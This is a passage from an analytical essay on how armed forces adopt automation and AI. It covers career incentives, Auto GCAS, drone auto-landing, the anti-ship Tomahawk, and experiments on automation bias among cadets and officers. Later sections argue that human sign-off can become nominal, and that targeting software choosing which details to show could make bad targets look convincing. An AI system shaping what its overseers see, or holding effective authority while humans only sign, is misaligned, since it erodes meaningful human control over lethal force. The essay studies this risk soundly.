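Air Force drone crews are a reasonable test of Rosen's claim about careers. Zimmerman and colleagues describe a service that ranks fighter pilots first, bomber pilots second and everyone else after them. One of their interviewees thought a space or cyber officer was unlikely to become chief of the Air Force "unless your chief gets fired".

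For years, flying drones looked like a poor career move in the Air Force. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that drone pilots had been promoted at below-average rates by 20 of 24 promotion boards since 2006. Air Force officials said that commanders had often sent their less competitive pilots to drone squadrons when the service was expanding them quickly. If so, the boards may not have been penalizing drone work, but the commanders' choices suggest that they valued it less than other flying.

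In a 2019 report, the same auditors found that drone pilots' promotion rates had been broadly similar to other pilots' since 2013 and had risen over time. Rosen could point out that drones became a normal part of the Air Force as their pilots' prospects improved. But even when poor prospects made the work unattractive, the Air Force was flying drones around the clock in Iraq and Afghanistan because commanders on the ground and Gates demanded it.

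A dispute over a medal shows the influence of service culture where almost no career interest was involved. In February 2013 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal, for people such as drone and cyber operators who affected a battle from far away. It would have ranked above the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart, which goes to the wounded. Veterans' groups and many members of Congress were furious that an award for remote operators could rank above one for troops wounded in combat. Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, cancelled the medal two months later, and in 2016 the Pentagon instead introduced an "R", for remote, that crews could wear on existing medals. The critics cared a great deal about courage and physical risk, but cancelling the medal did not limit how often drones fired.

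The Army is now creating careers for AI specialists, which on Rosen's theory should matter more than any medal, but so far these career fields are small. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent* that the new AI and machine-learning field, known as 49B, is too limited to meet the wider force's needs. Steckler notes that the Army will assign its new robotics technicians only to brigades and larger formations, well above the level of the soldiers who would use most of the drones. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command, with its own career fields, would be a bigger step. War on the Rocks expects AI to stay confined to a few early-adopting offices unless the Pentagon builds up its workforce, even though officials have already removed many of the rules that slowed adoption.

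Services can also try to change their culture directly. *Cultivating a Warrior Ethos in the Air Force* (Krueger, Lytell and colleagues, 2026) describes an overhaul of Air Force training that aims to give all airmen a shared identity regardless of their job. If it succeeds, future airmen may care less about who or what flies the aircraft.

### Combat drones as wingmen

In 2014 Scharre found it significant that a drone instructor, not a fighter pilot, had written an article calling for an unmanned air-to-air fighter. By 2025 the Air Force was flying two prototypes of such aircraft, the YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, whose names include "F" for fighter. But these aircraft are meant to accompany piloted fighters as wingmen, and in 2023 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall gave a planning figure of 1,000 of them, two for each of 500 crewed jets.

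A pilot at the centre with drones in support looks a lot like the pairing of the Apache helicopter with the Shadow drone. The design also makes practical sense, because a pilot flying nearby can communicate with the drones over short radio links that are hard to jam, and can see things that a remote operator in Nevada can't.

But keeping the pilot in charge may require giving the drones more autonomy. The Apache crews had little attention to spare for the Shadow, and a fighter pilot in combat will have even less for two fast jet drones. The drones will have to fly, manoeuvre and search by themselves, perhaps leaving the pilot to decide only whether to attack. Steckler thinks capable autonomy is probably close for aircraft of this size, which can carry far better computers and sensors than small drones. Pilots may well come to want this autonomy, because leading several aircraft is a grander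 job than flying alone, and a pilot can lead more drones if each one needs less attention.

### Judgment over killing as an officer's work

Some officers oppose autonomous weapons because they think that deciding whom to kill, and answering for it, is the core of their profession.

Ray Ramos bases this argument on his worst decision. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

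The story is an odd one to use in defence of human judgment, and Ramos accepts that AI might have prevented the mistake by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. But he objects to letting the machine decide. He argues that a soldier in close combat has to work out what people intend. A child crouching by a road, for example, may be hurt, hiding, playing or planting a bomb. Ramos says that "AI computes; it does not judge," by which he means that software compares patterns and produces probabilities.

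This combines a claim about ability with a claim about responsibility. The claim about ability is weaker. Ramos says that AI "structurally cannot" replace a human here, but better models have since managed many tasks that once seemed to need human understanding, and Ramos had excellent information in 2009 and still got it wrong. Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons tend to compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons well. The claim about responsibility is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the machine being bad at the job. An officer could think a weapon more accurate than any human and still believe that a person should decide to kill and then have to live with the decision.

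According to *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the *Australian Army Journal*, society gives soldiers trust and considerable freedom to govern themselves, and in return they accept "unlimited liability", meaning that they risk their own lives and take other people's. On this view, an army that handed decisions to kill to AI would give up part of what makes it a profession. The article calls meaningful human control over lethal force "non-negotiable", but it distinguishes attacks on people from defensive systems like the Phalanx that shoot at objects.

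Other officers and former officers share some of this wariness. In Prosthetic Gods' *Retired Predator Pilot Reflects on Autonomous Weapons*, Joseph Chapa, a former Predator pilot who became the Department of the Air Force's first chief AI ethics officer, warns against blind faith in statistical prediction in war. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that some current military leaders have also urged caution.

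Unlike the other arguments in this section, the professional argument could still act as a restraint if the technology and drone crews' careers improved. But it leaves large gaps, since Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude and on the open ocean, where much of a war between the United States and China would probably take place. Many airmen are also less worried about these weapons to begin with. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that with experienced operators and suitable controls, they can make the use of force more ethical.

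Officers can also keep the principle while exercising their judgment earlier, as Directive 3000.09 already allows. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph from the US Army War College Press, urges the Pentagon to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon and to define good human judgment across the whole engagement. Officers who accepted that definition could release an autonomous weapon without feeling that they had given up the core of their profession.

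### Party control in China

In China, the strongest institutional reason to withhold authority from AI is political. The People's Liberation Army serves the Communist Party, which has elaborate ways to keep it loyal. A political officer works alongside the commander, usually with equal rank, and a Party committee makes the unit's major decisions. In an emergency, the commander may act alone and explain afterwards.

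The Party's leaders have recently shown how little they trust their generals. In October 2025 they expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior general. The leaders also distrust their commanders' competence. For about a decade, Chinese military newspapers have complained that some commanders can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises.

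A regime with these worries has good reason not to let units use autonomous weapons freely. Soldiers can refuse to join a mutiny, and a political officer can report one, but a drone swarm would attack for whoever had the codes. The Party committee would also have little left to decide once the swarm was in the air.

The same distrust can also make machines attractive. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A leader who remembers that may want weapons that don't depend on an officer's consent, and one who thinks his commanders can't make decisions may prefer software that can. Party control is therefore mainly an obstacle to giving authority to AI controlled by local units. It is much less of an obstacle to a system controlled by the top leadership, which could direct far more weapons.

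Outsiders can see little of how Chinese commanders weigh these considerations, so any forecast is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, a conversation with Horowitz, includes the worry that American companies will make the breakthroughs while bureaucracy slows their government, and China will get there later but adopt faster. Distrust of officers might slow China's adoption too, but not necessarily in the same areas as the American restraints.

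### Resistance to losing a role

The American cases look much more like resistance to losing a role than resistance to machines. Army aviators kept the Shadow drone in a supporting job, though the infantry had liked it. The Air Force objected to automation in the cockpit, while the Army, which cared less about cockpits, did not. Rivalry between services can even make one take on work it doesn't much want. According to Zimmerman and colleagues, Builder thought the Air Force didn't consider close support of ground troops its main mission but would never give it up, because another service might then create a rival air arm. A service could embrace autonomous weapons for the same reason.

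Many officers stand to gain from AI. According to Steckler, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US military could process in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude had raised it to 5,000. The head of a targeting section at a large headquarters, for example, now supplies the commander with far more targets and has a stronger case for staff and money. Nobody in the section has lost a flying job or a command, and the software has taken over work that most of them probably found tedious.

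The Australian article illustrates how easily the two attitudes fit together. It insists that people must authorise lethal force, but also recommends AI for planning, specialist "AI officers" and new career paths for them. To keep officers' judgment sharp, it suggests they make their own plans to compare with the machine's and sometimes practise with the AI switched off. It cites Australian gunners, who independently check computer-generated firing data by hand before they shoot. These are good habits, but the checking takes time that the software is supposed to save.

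This is a problem for the sceptics' argument, because the kind of broad authority that matters for AI risk would mostly cover headquarters work, such as ranking targets and assigning weapons to them, where culture and career interest seem to resist AI least. Sceptics can answer that a system able to run a campaign would threaten generals, who have more power to block it than helicopter pilots do. That is a fair point about formal authority. But a general who follows the software's advice keeps the rank, the staff and the credit for winning, so career interest gives generals a strong reason to keep signing the orders but a much weaker one to keep making the decisions.

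### Clinging to what a service has adopted

The Shadow's later years suggest another problem for the sceptics. Having resisted a larger role for drones, Army Aviation then spent a decade defending its unsuccessful pairing of the Shadow with the Apache. When mid-ranking officers questioned the project, their seniors blamed poor leadership or lack of effort, and units learned to report progress. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, largely because the squadron had taken the pairing further than any other unit. It had been the first to qualify Apache and Shadow crews together at the highest level of aerial gunnery, in training the Army had arranged around the Shadow's limitations. In 2024, months after announcing the end of the programme, the Army was still publishing papers praising it.

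Officers' career interests had reversed. Before a service adopts a system, ambitious officers have reason to avoid it, but once their superiors are committed to it, they have reason to make it look good. Rosen's remedy, a new promotion path, strengthens this effect by creating officers whose careers depend on the system. If a military gave an AI system standing authority and it started to make strange choices, the officers best placed to notice might be those who had risen by running it. They would also have better excuses than the Shadow's defenders did, because a bad choice of target can be mistaken for bad luck, while everyone could see when a Shadow failed to take off.

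The Army eventually gave up the Shadow drone, which squadrons had been quietly abandoning for years. Such local common sense is a safeguard, but only when units can do without the machine. A squadron commander can leave a drone in its hangar, while a battery that gets its targets from a distant headquarters may not know which of them the software chose.

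## How long earlier automation took to be accepted

Sceptics also point out that armed forces took decades to accept some machines that plainly worked, and might take at least as long to accept an AI system that directs weapons. The most relevant cases are machines that could act without human approval, because a machine that needs approval requires much less trust.

### A computer that takes the controls

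The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. Usually the jet is working perfectly, but its pilot has lost track of which way is up, become distracted, or passed out in a hard turn. Such crashes, called "controlled flight into terrain" (CFIT), account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a web page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system.

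The Air Force first tried six different warning systems on the F-16, but Amy Burns, who managed its research on collision avoidance, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. Unconscious pilots couldn't respond, and conscious ones often ignored the warnings or switched them off because they came too early.

Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, explain why better warnings would not have helped. Test pilots flew at the ground under different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The results suggested that pilots find an intervention annoying if it comes more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would clear the ground. But even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to respond reliably to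 a warning. Any warning early enough to work would therefore be too early for pilots to tolerate, so the engineers had the computer fly the recovery itself. It works like this:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain's height.
2. In flight, the computer uses GPS and motion sensors to locate the jet on the map, and extracts a profile of the highest ground ahead.
3. It constantly calculates the path the jet would follow if a hard pull-up began at that moment.
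4. When that path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
5. Once the jet is clear of the ground, the pilot gets the controls back.

The computer checks the path the jet would take in a pull-up, not just where the jet is heading, so a pilot can dive at a hillside for as long as a pull-up would still work. Burns said the system acts with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds to spare, while *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, gives 1.5 seconds. At 600 miles an hour, a jet covers about 1,300 feet in 1.5 seconds. Pilots can override the system.

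The engineers followed three design rules, in order of priority. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* sets them out:

- **Do no harm.** The system must not send the jet out of control or exceed what the aircraft or pilot can withstand.
- **Do not impede.** It must leave the pilot free to fly low, fight, drop weapons and keep close formation.
- **Avoid collisions.** It must steer the jet away from the ground.

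Avoiding collisions comes last, even though it is the whole purpose of the system. In practice, as the FAA VAIL project explains, the software does nothing if it can't establish that the danger is real or that acting would make the flight safer. This probably did a lot to make the system acceptable. It also means that pilots gave up only a few seconds of control, when they had almost no time left to use it.

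### Thirty years on the way to the F-16

Work on the system began in 1984, on an experimental F-16. The first version relied on a radar altimeter and worked in only some flight conditions. Engineers added the digital map in the early 1990s. Airman Magazine describes the system as fully functional by then, but Niedober and colleagues date the first version that worked across the jet's full range of flight to 1998. For most of the years in between, the test team used it only to support other experiments. Air Force funding had run out by 1996, and Sweden joined the project to keep it going.

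The Air Force then had a full working version and still took 16 years to field it, partly because pilots disliked it. According to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of air-safety slides, the system "met fierce resistance from the pilot community". Pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, so the test team at first let them override the system at any time. NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that extensive testing and talks with other test pilots later changed that attitude.

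Koltai and colleagues, who studied 15 of the system's test pilots, also heard the saying "CFIT weeds out the weak". Some decision-makers believed that good pilots don't crash and so don't need help. Several of the test pilots thought the system would be good for their colleagues but unnecessary for themselves. There were also rumours, including one that the system had failed on a jet that crashed, although that jet had never carried it.

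But much of the delay had more ordinary causes. Combat equipment tended to get money before safety equipment. The Air Force had also halted the programme because of a flawed analysis. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed it in 2003 and found that it counted accidents but not flying hours, so it could not show the crash rate per hour flown. Mapes obtained the hours and found that most deaths in fighters and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical faults. He calculated that every dollar spent on Auto GCAS would save $65 in aircraft.

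His timing was good, because in May 2003 the Defense Secretary had ordered the services to halve their accidents. A later Pentagon study concluded that fighters could meet that goal only with Auto GCAS, and the Pentagon's safety council put in $2.5 million to restart the work. This fits Posen's theory of military innovation fairly well, with civilian pressure from above and an unconventional officer below, though the pressure came from concern about accidents rather than a foreign threat.

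By late 2010 the Air Force Research Laboratory had flown 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic pull-ups and no failures. The F-16 programme office began fitting the system to newer F-16s in September 2014, though Air Force Reserve Command dates the first installations to 2013. Installation on older F-16s had to wait because their analogue flight computers had no software to modify.

Two F-16 pilots died in the last two months of 2014 when they flew into the sea or the ground. During the same weeks, Auto GCAS saved its first two pilots. One of the pilots it saved had known both dead men, and wrote to the laboratory that the system might have prevented both crashes.

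By the latest count, the system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, gave these figures in early December 2026 while announcing that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The record is less clear for the F-22, which uses a simpler version with a minimum altitude set by the pilot. *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* (Popular Science) reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 saves and Lockheed counts only one. In one of the disputed cases, the software only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the jet.

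Later adoption was uneven. The F-35 got the system in 2019, about five years ahead of an earlier plan. The Navy was much slower, even though it could see the Air Force's results. Defense Daily's *Super Hornet Program Directed To Install Auto Ground Collision System* reports that the Navy's Super Hornet programme began pursuing the system only after a House committee put a requirement into its defence bill for fiscal 2019. The programme's manager said that testing could be expensive, "because how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground". The Navy has since acknowledged that the system could have prevented several fatal crashes over two decades, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (September 2026) reports that installation is about to begin.

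### Drones that land themselves

The Army accepted automatic landing for its drones with little resistance. By 2009 its Shadow drones could land themselves, and it was buying the larger Gray Eagle, which would also land itself. Gray Eagles had completed 20,000 automatic launches and recoveries by September 2013, according to the maker's figures in Unmanned Systems Technology (2013).

The Air Force still had officers fly the closely related Predator by hand, even during landing. A pilot stationed at the runway handled take-off and landing to avoid the delay of a satellite link (The Register, 2009). John Young, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, criticised this practice as he left office in April 2009, saying the Air Force had ignored his instruction to fit automatic landing to every Predator. *Air Force Defends Against Criticism On Drone Losses* (Malenic) reports an Air Force officer's reply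 that the service would eventually add the feature to its large drones.

Young had Pentagon figures showing that the Air Force had acquired 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 of them in serious accidents, according to Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009). The Pentagon blamed human error for 36% of the losses. Only 15% of the accidents happened during landing, so even a perfect automatic landing system could have saved at most about ten aircraft in fifteen years. The Pentagon expected automatic landing, combined with other improvements to the control stations, to cut losses by 25%. A spokesman later attributed many of the human errors to problems with those stations.

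It is also hard to show that the Army did better. The same spokesman had no Army figures, and comparing accident rates across fleets can mislead anyway. *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018) discusses an earlier comparison that gave the Predator 14.2 accidents per 100,000 flight hours and the A-10 attack jet 1.6. By the end of the period studied, Predators had flown about 141,000 hours and A-10s more than 4.3 million. Accident rates generally fall as a fleet gains experience, so some of the gap came from the Predator fleet's inexperience.

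Automation did not rid the Army of human error either. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* attributes an average of 41% of Gray Eagle accidents over five years to human error. That figure includes less serious accidents, so it isn't directly comparable with the Predator's 36%. In one accident, the crew had not made sure that the control station had its terrain data, and the drone flew into the ground.

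Automatic landing was probably worth having, and the Air Force was slow to adopt it. But the accident figures don't support the claim that pilots' pride caused the loss of a third of its Predators.

### The missile that looked for its own ship

The anti-ship Tomahawk is the example closest to the question of authority to use force. It flew to where a ship was supposed to be, searched the area with its own radar and attacked what it found. According to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, the US Navy fired its first production Tomahawk from a ship in March 1980 and declared the missile ready for service in March 1983.

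A common explanation for the withdrawal of the Tomahawk anti-ship missile in the 1990s is that commanders could not be sure what it would hit. They had good reason to doubt it, because the fleet of the time could not reliably identify and target ships several hundred miles away, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, an independent association for naval professionals. The missile was also slow, flying at about three-quarters of the speed of sound. It would take about half an hour to fly 250 nautical miles, and in that time a ship making 30 knots could move 15 nautical miles in any direction. The missile might then have to search some 700 square nautical miles of sea, which could also contain neutral merchant ships.

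A commander could worry about all that without objecting to a machine choosing the target, because the problem was the information available at launch. The Navy had another reason to drop the missile after the Cold War, when the Soviet fleet was less of a threat. Naval Gazing (2020), a naval history site, describes great dissatisfaction with the missile but also a case for keeping it, since Soviet crews would have had to fear an attack from beyond the horizon at any time. The Navy converted the missiles to attack targets on land.

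The Navy gave up the missile, which searched for targets on its own, but kept the network built to find targets for it. The network told people where ships were, and during the 1991 Gulf War the coalition used its data to enforce the blockade of Iraq without having to check every ship individually.

### The cases compared

| | Auto GCAS | Army automatic landing | Air Force automatic landing | Anti-ship Tomahawk |
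|---|---|---|---|---|
| First demonstrated | Work began in 1984; full version in 1998 | Before 2009, on the Shadow | The Army had shown by 2009 that it worked | First production Tomahawk fired from a ship in 1980 |
| Fielded | 2014, on the F-16 | By 2009 on the Shadow, then on the Gray Eagle | Still only planned in 2009 | 1983; withdrawn in the 1990s |
| What it could do unasked | Take the controls for a few seconds | Land the drone | Land the drone | Search for a ship and attack it |
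| What delayed it | Unfinished technology, lack of money, a flawed analysis, pilots' resistance | No obvious resistance | Insistence on a pilot at the controls | Little delay before fielding; poor targeting information afterwards |
| What ended the delay | An order to cut accidents, better data, expected savings | Does not apply | Pentagon criticism brought a promise to add it | Does not apply |

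These cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and they may not be representative. Auto GCAS is famous partly because it took so long. Writers have less reason to write about automation that a service adopted promptly, such as the automatic modes in air and missile defence. A history based on the well-known cases may therefore make resistance look more common than it was.

The length of a delay also depends on where one starts counting. Auto GCAS took 30 years from the first research, 16 from the first full version, and about seven from the start of serious work on an operational system in 2007. The sceptics' case depends on how many years a working machine sat unused because people would not trust it. For Auto GCAS that was at most 16, and lack of money and the flawed analysis account for some of those.

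Each of these machines also did one specific job, unlike a general adviser, and everyone could tell when it was doing it. A pilot knows immediately when a computer has taken the controls and can object, but a commander who gradually relies more on software to choose targets may never notice a point at which it took over the decision.

The cases also suggest that automation accepted slowly tends to stay accepted. Auto GCAS spread from the F-16 to other aircraft and other countries, and nobody seems to have seriously proposed removing it. Some pilots began to rely on it. Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that it would change how they flew, and one was already more comfortable flying lower. The anti-ship Tomahawk is the exception, but the Navy lost little by giving it up because it could convert the missile to another use. For the AI-risk debate, a restraint that holds for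 sixteen years and then disappears is mostly a delay rather than a refusal, though the delay could be very valuable.

### Whether present AI would have it easier

In some ways military AI has a much easier path than Auto GCAS did. Auto GCAS had to compete for money as a safety device, and its supporters eventually promoted it as a combat improvement too. AI is already seen as a combat technology, and political leaders are pressing the services to adopt it. Newer F-16s got Auto GCAS quickly because they needed only new software, and a headquarters that already has the computers would also need only new software to add an AI adviser. Generational change may help too, since test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that the younger "Nintendo" generation accepted automation more readily than older pilots did.

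AI that flies combat missions is more likely to meet the resistance that earlier automation met. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that an AI-flown F-16, specially modified for such tests, used data from an infrared sensor to steer into position to intercept a T-38 training jet. Fighter pilots take much of their pride in getting into position for an attack. They resisted Auto GCAS even though it did none of that work for them.

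The evidence that won people over will be harder to produce for AI. If the 1,670 test pull-ups were independent and realistic, they give 95% confidence that Auto GCAS fails less than about once in 550 uses. The engineers tested one fixed manoeuvre, and a cockpit recording can show whether it saved a jet. An AI targeting adviser must handle far more varied situations, and its maker may replace the underlying model within months. When a commander rejects its advice, people may never find out whether the advice was right.

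Weaker evidence should slow acceptance, but it could also keep users from noticing errors, which was one of the main things that used to slow it. Pilots turned against the old warning systems because they noticed every false alarm. If Auto GCAS pulled up for no reason, the pilot would feel it at once and complain after landing. An officer who approves a wrong target from a list of several hundred may never learn of the mistake, because the building has been destroyed and the report records a successful strike.

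## Human approval that depends on the machine's judgment

A military could respect every restraint described so far and still let software decide whom it attacks. An officer would sign for each strike, so there would be someone to hold liable. The software would only make recommendations, so Directive 3000.09 would not treat it as an autonomous weapon, and nobody would lose a command or a flying job. But if the officer signed almost everything the software proposed, the software would hold the effective authority, because replacing it could change what the military bombs far more than replacing the officer would.

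Human approval that depends on the machine's judgment is the most serious objection to premise 2 of the sceptical argument, the claim that legal and organisational restraints make militaries unwilling to give AI standing authority. Even if the premise is entirely true of formal authority, it could offer little protection. The restraints may also encourage militaries to rely on this kind of approval, because a human signature is the easiest way to satisfy most of them.

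Public opinion probably has a similar effect. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. Support for military AI fell as automation increased, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country, but people did not object to every military use of AI. A government that worries about voters therefore has a good reason to require human approval for each strike, but much less reason to check how long the person spent on the decision.

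### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone acts on the machine's bad advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Before the current AI systems existed, *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) warned that people running nuclear early-warning systems might defer to the machine in a crisis instead of using their own judgment.

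Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output in favour of human judgment even when the machine is more reliable. The usual military example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. The warship captain who put off an AI update during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis may also have shown algorithm aversion, but if the update wasn't ready, delaying it was sensible.

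Algorithm aversion supports the sceptics' case, because officers who distrust machines will not hand decisions to them. But it is an undesirable safeguard because it also leads people to ignore machines when they are right.

Effective authority can also move to a machine without any bias. Suppose software judges 99 targets in 100 correctly, and an officer with a few minutes to look judges 90 correctly. An officer who wants to avoid mistakes should then overrule the software only with very good evidence. The officer would be relying on the software about as much as its accuracy warrants, which isn't automation bias, but the software would determine nearly every outcome. So even if an experiment finds little automation bias, which reflects well on officers' judgment, the officers may still be deciding almost nothing.

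As a machine becomes more reliable, people may also trust it when they shouldn't, because they stop checking its output. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### What cadets and soldiers did with AI advice

Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies on cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers. They invited 529 cadets in May 2025, and 236 took part. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all aged 25 or under with some university education, from an earlier nine-country survey.

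Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with some of these features obscured and only seven or ten seconds for each round. In most rounds, after they answered, they got a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the recommendation right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

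The main comparison uses the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated for rounds where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

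The cadets were less than half as likely to follow bad advice. They also, sensibly, changed their answers more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference.

Some of the gap between the groups may come from skill. The public scored close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so they had hardly learned the task, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the cadets' advantage remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores. Timing may also explain some of the gap, because the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when AI was much more familiar.

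The finding of widespread algorithm aversion looks less reliable. The researchers say they analysed only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But they analysed 516 rounds for the cadets, which is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which the AI gave any advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). If the analysis included all of these, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The true rate of aversion could then be far below 44%. The researchers also accept that they can't separate distrust of the AI from ordinary confidence in one's first answer.

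*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, comes closer to real targeting. The team built a replica of an AI decision-support system used for targeting. They ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), and found no automation bias. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed.

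This is the best experimental evidence the sceptics have, because the participants were military personnel and the software resembled the real thing. Shereshevsky warns that it is one study with clear limitations. A reader of Schneier's blog asked whether soldiers behave as they would in a war when they know researchers are watching, which seems a fair question. Someone can also be suspicious of software in general, and reluctant to approve its recommendations, without noticing which ones are wrong.

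The gap between human and machine advice disappeared when participants got more detailed information about the target. That is reassuring if the details help people judge the recommendation. But in a real headquarters, the software that recommends a target may also choose which details to show, and a few selected facts can make a bad target look convincing. An interface designed to overcome soldiers' aversion to machine advice could therefore remove much of the restraint seen in the experiment.

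### What officers say they trust and what they use

Senior officers express many doubts about AI, but they don't necessarily refuse to use it. For *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. He gave them different scenarios and asked how much they trusted and supported the AI in each. Compared with a baseline group, trust was 18.8% lower when AI handled strategic decisions under a machine's oversight, and 10.5% lower when humans oversaw it.

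For tactical decisions under machine oversight, however, officers' support was about 6.5% above the baseline, and they supported these systems significantly more than they trusted them. Lushenko calls this a "trust paradox". He suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they would not prefer, perhaps because they expect it to make their forces faster than the enemy's. He used a convenience sample, so the percentages may not hold for American officers in general. Even so, the gap between support and trust is a problem for the argument that distrust will restrain the use of these systems.

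A second experiment with officers at the same colleges suggests what would increase their trust in AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) showed each officer nine scenarios of a large war, randomly varying features of the AI such as its purpose, precision and independence. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for a moderately precise system to 0.70 for the most precise. Officers also trusted AI more when humans kept some control, when international rules governed it, and when it collected intelligence instead of carrying out strikes. Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow have also surveyed cadets. Kahn and colleagues summarise this research as showing that people trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it.

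Officers with these attitudes would probably resist an AI that launched strikes by itself. They would be much more comfortable with one that analysed intelligence and left them to approve strikes, especially as it became more accurate. Yet this arrangement would be the most likely to shift effective authority to the machine.

An earlier dispute about drones suggests that attitudes can also be a poor guide to behaviour. In 2014 and 2015 Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 American troops who direct, or help direct, air strikes from the ground. Almost 90% preferred a crewed aircraft to a drone when the enemy was close and the risk of hitting friendly troops was high. Troops with more experience of drones liked them slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their 2018 paper, *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, distinguishes confidence,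 the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it for the job.

Critics replied that many respondents had barely worked with drones. In *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, Askonas and Howard (2018) noted that in Iraq and Afghanistan there was one documented case of a drone hitting American troops, compared with dozens involving crewed aircraft, which also flew more. Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018), several of whom were drone pilots, objected in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* that the survey included observers who weren't qualified to control a strike. They also cited combat records from the battle for Sirte in Libya, where over 70% of strikes by Reaper drones were "danger close", near enough to put friendly forces at serious risk, and some landed within 25 metres of them.

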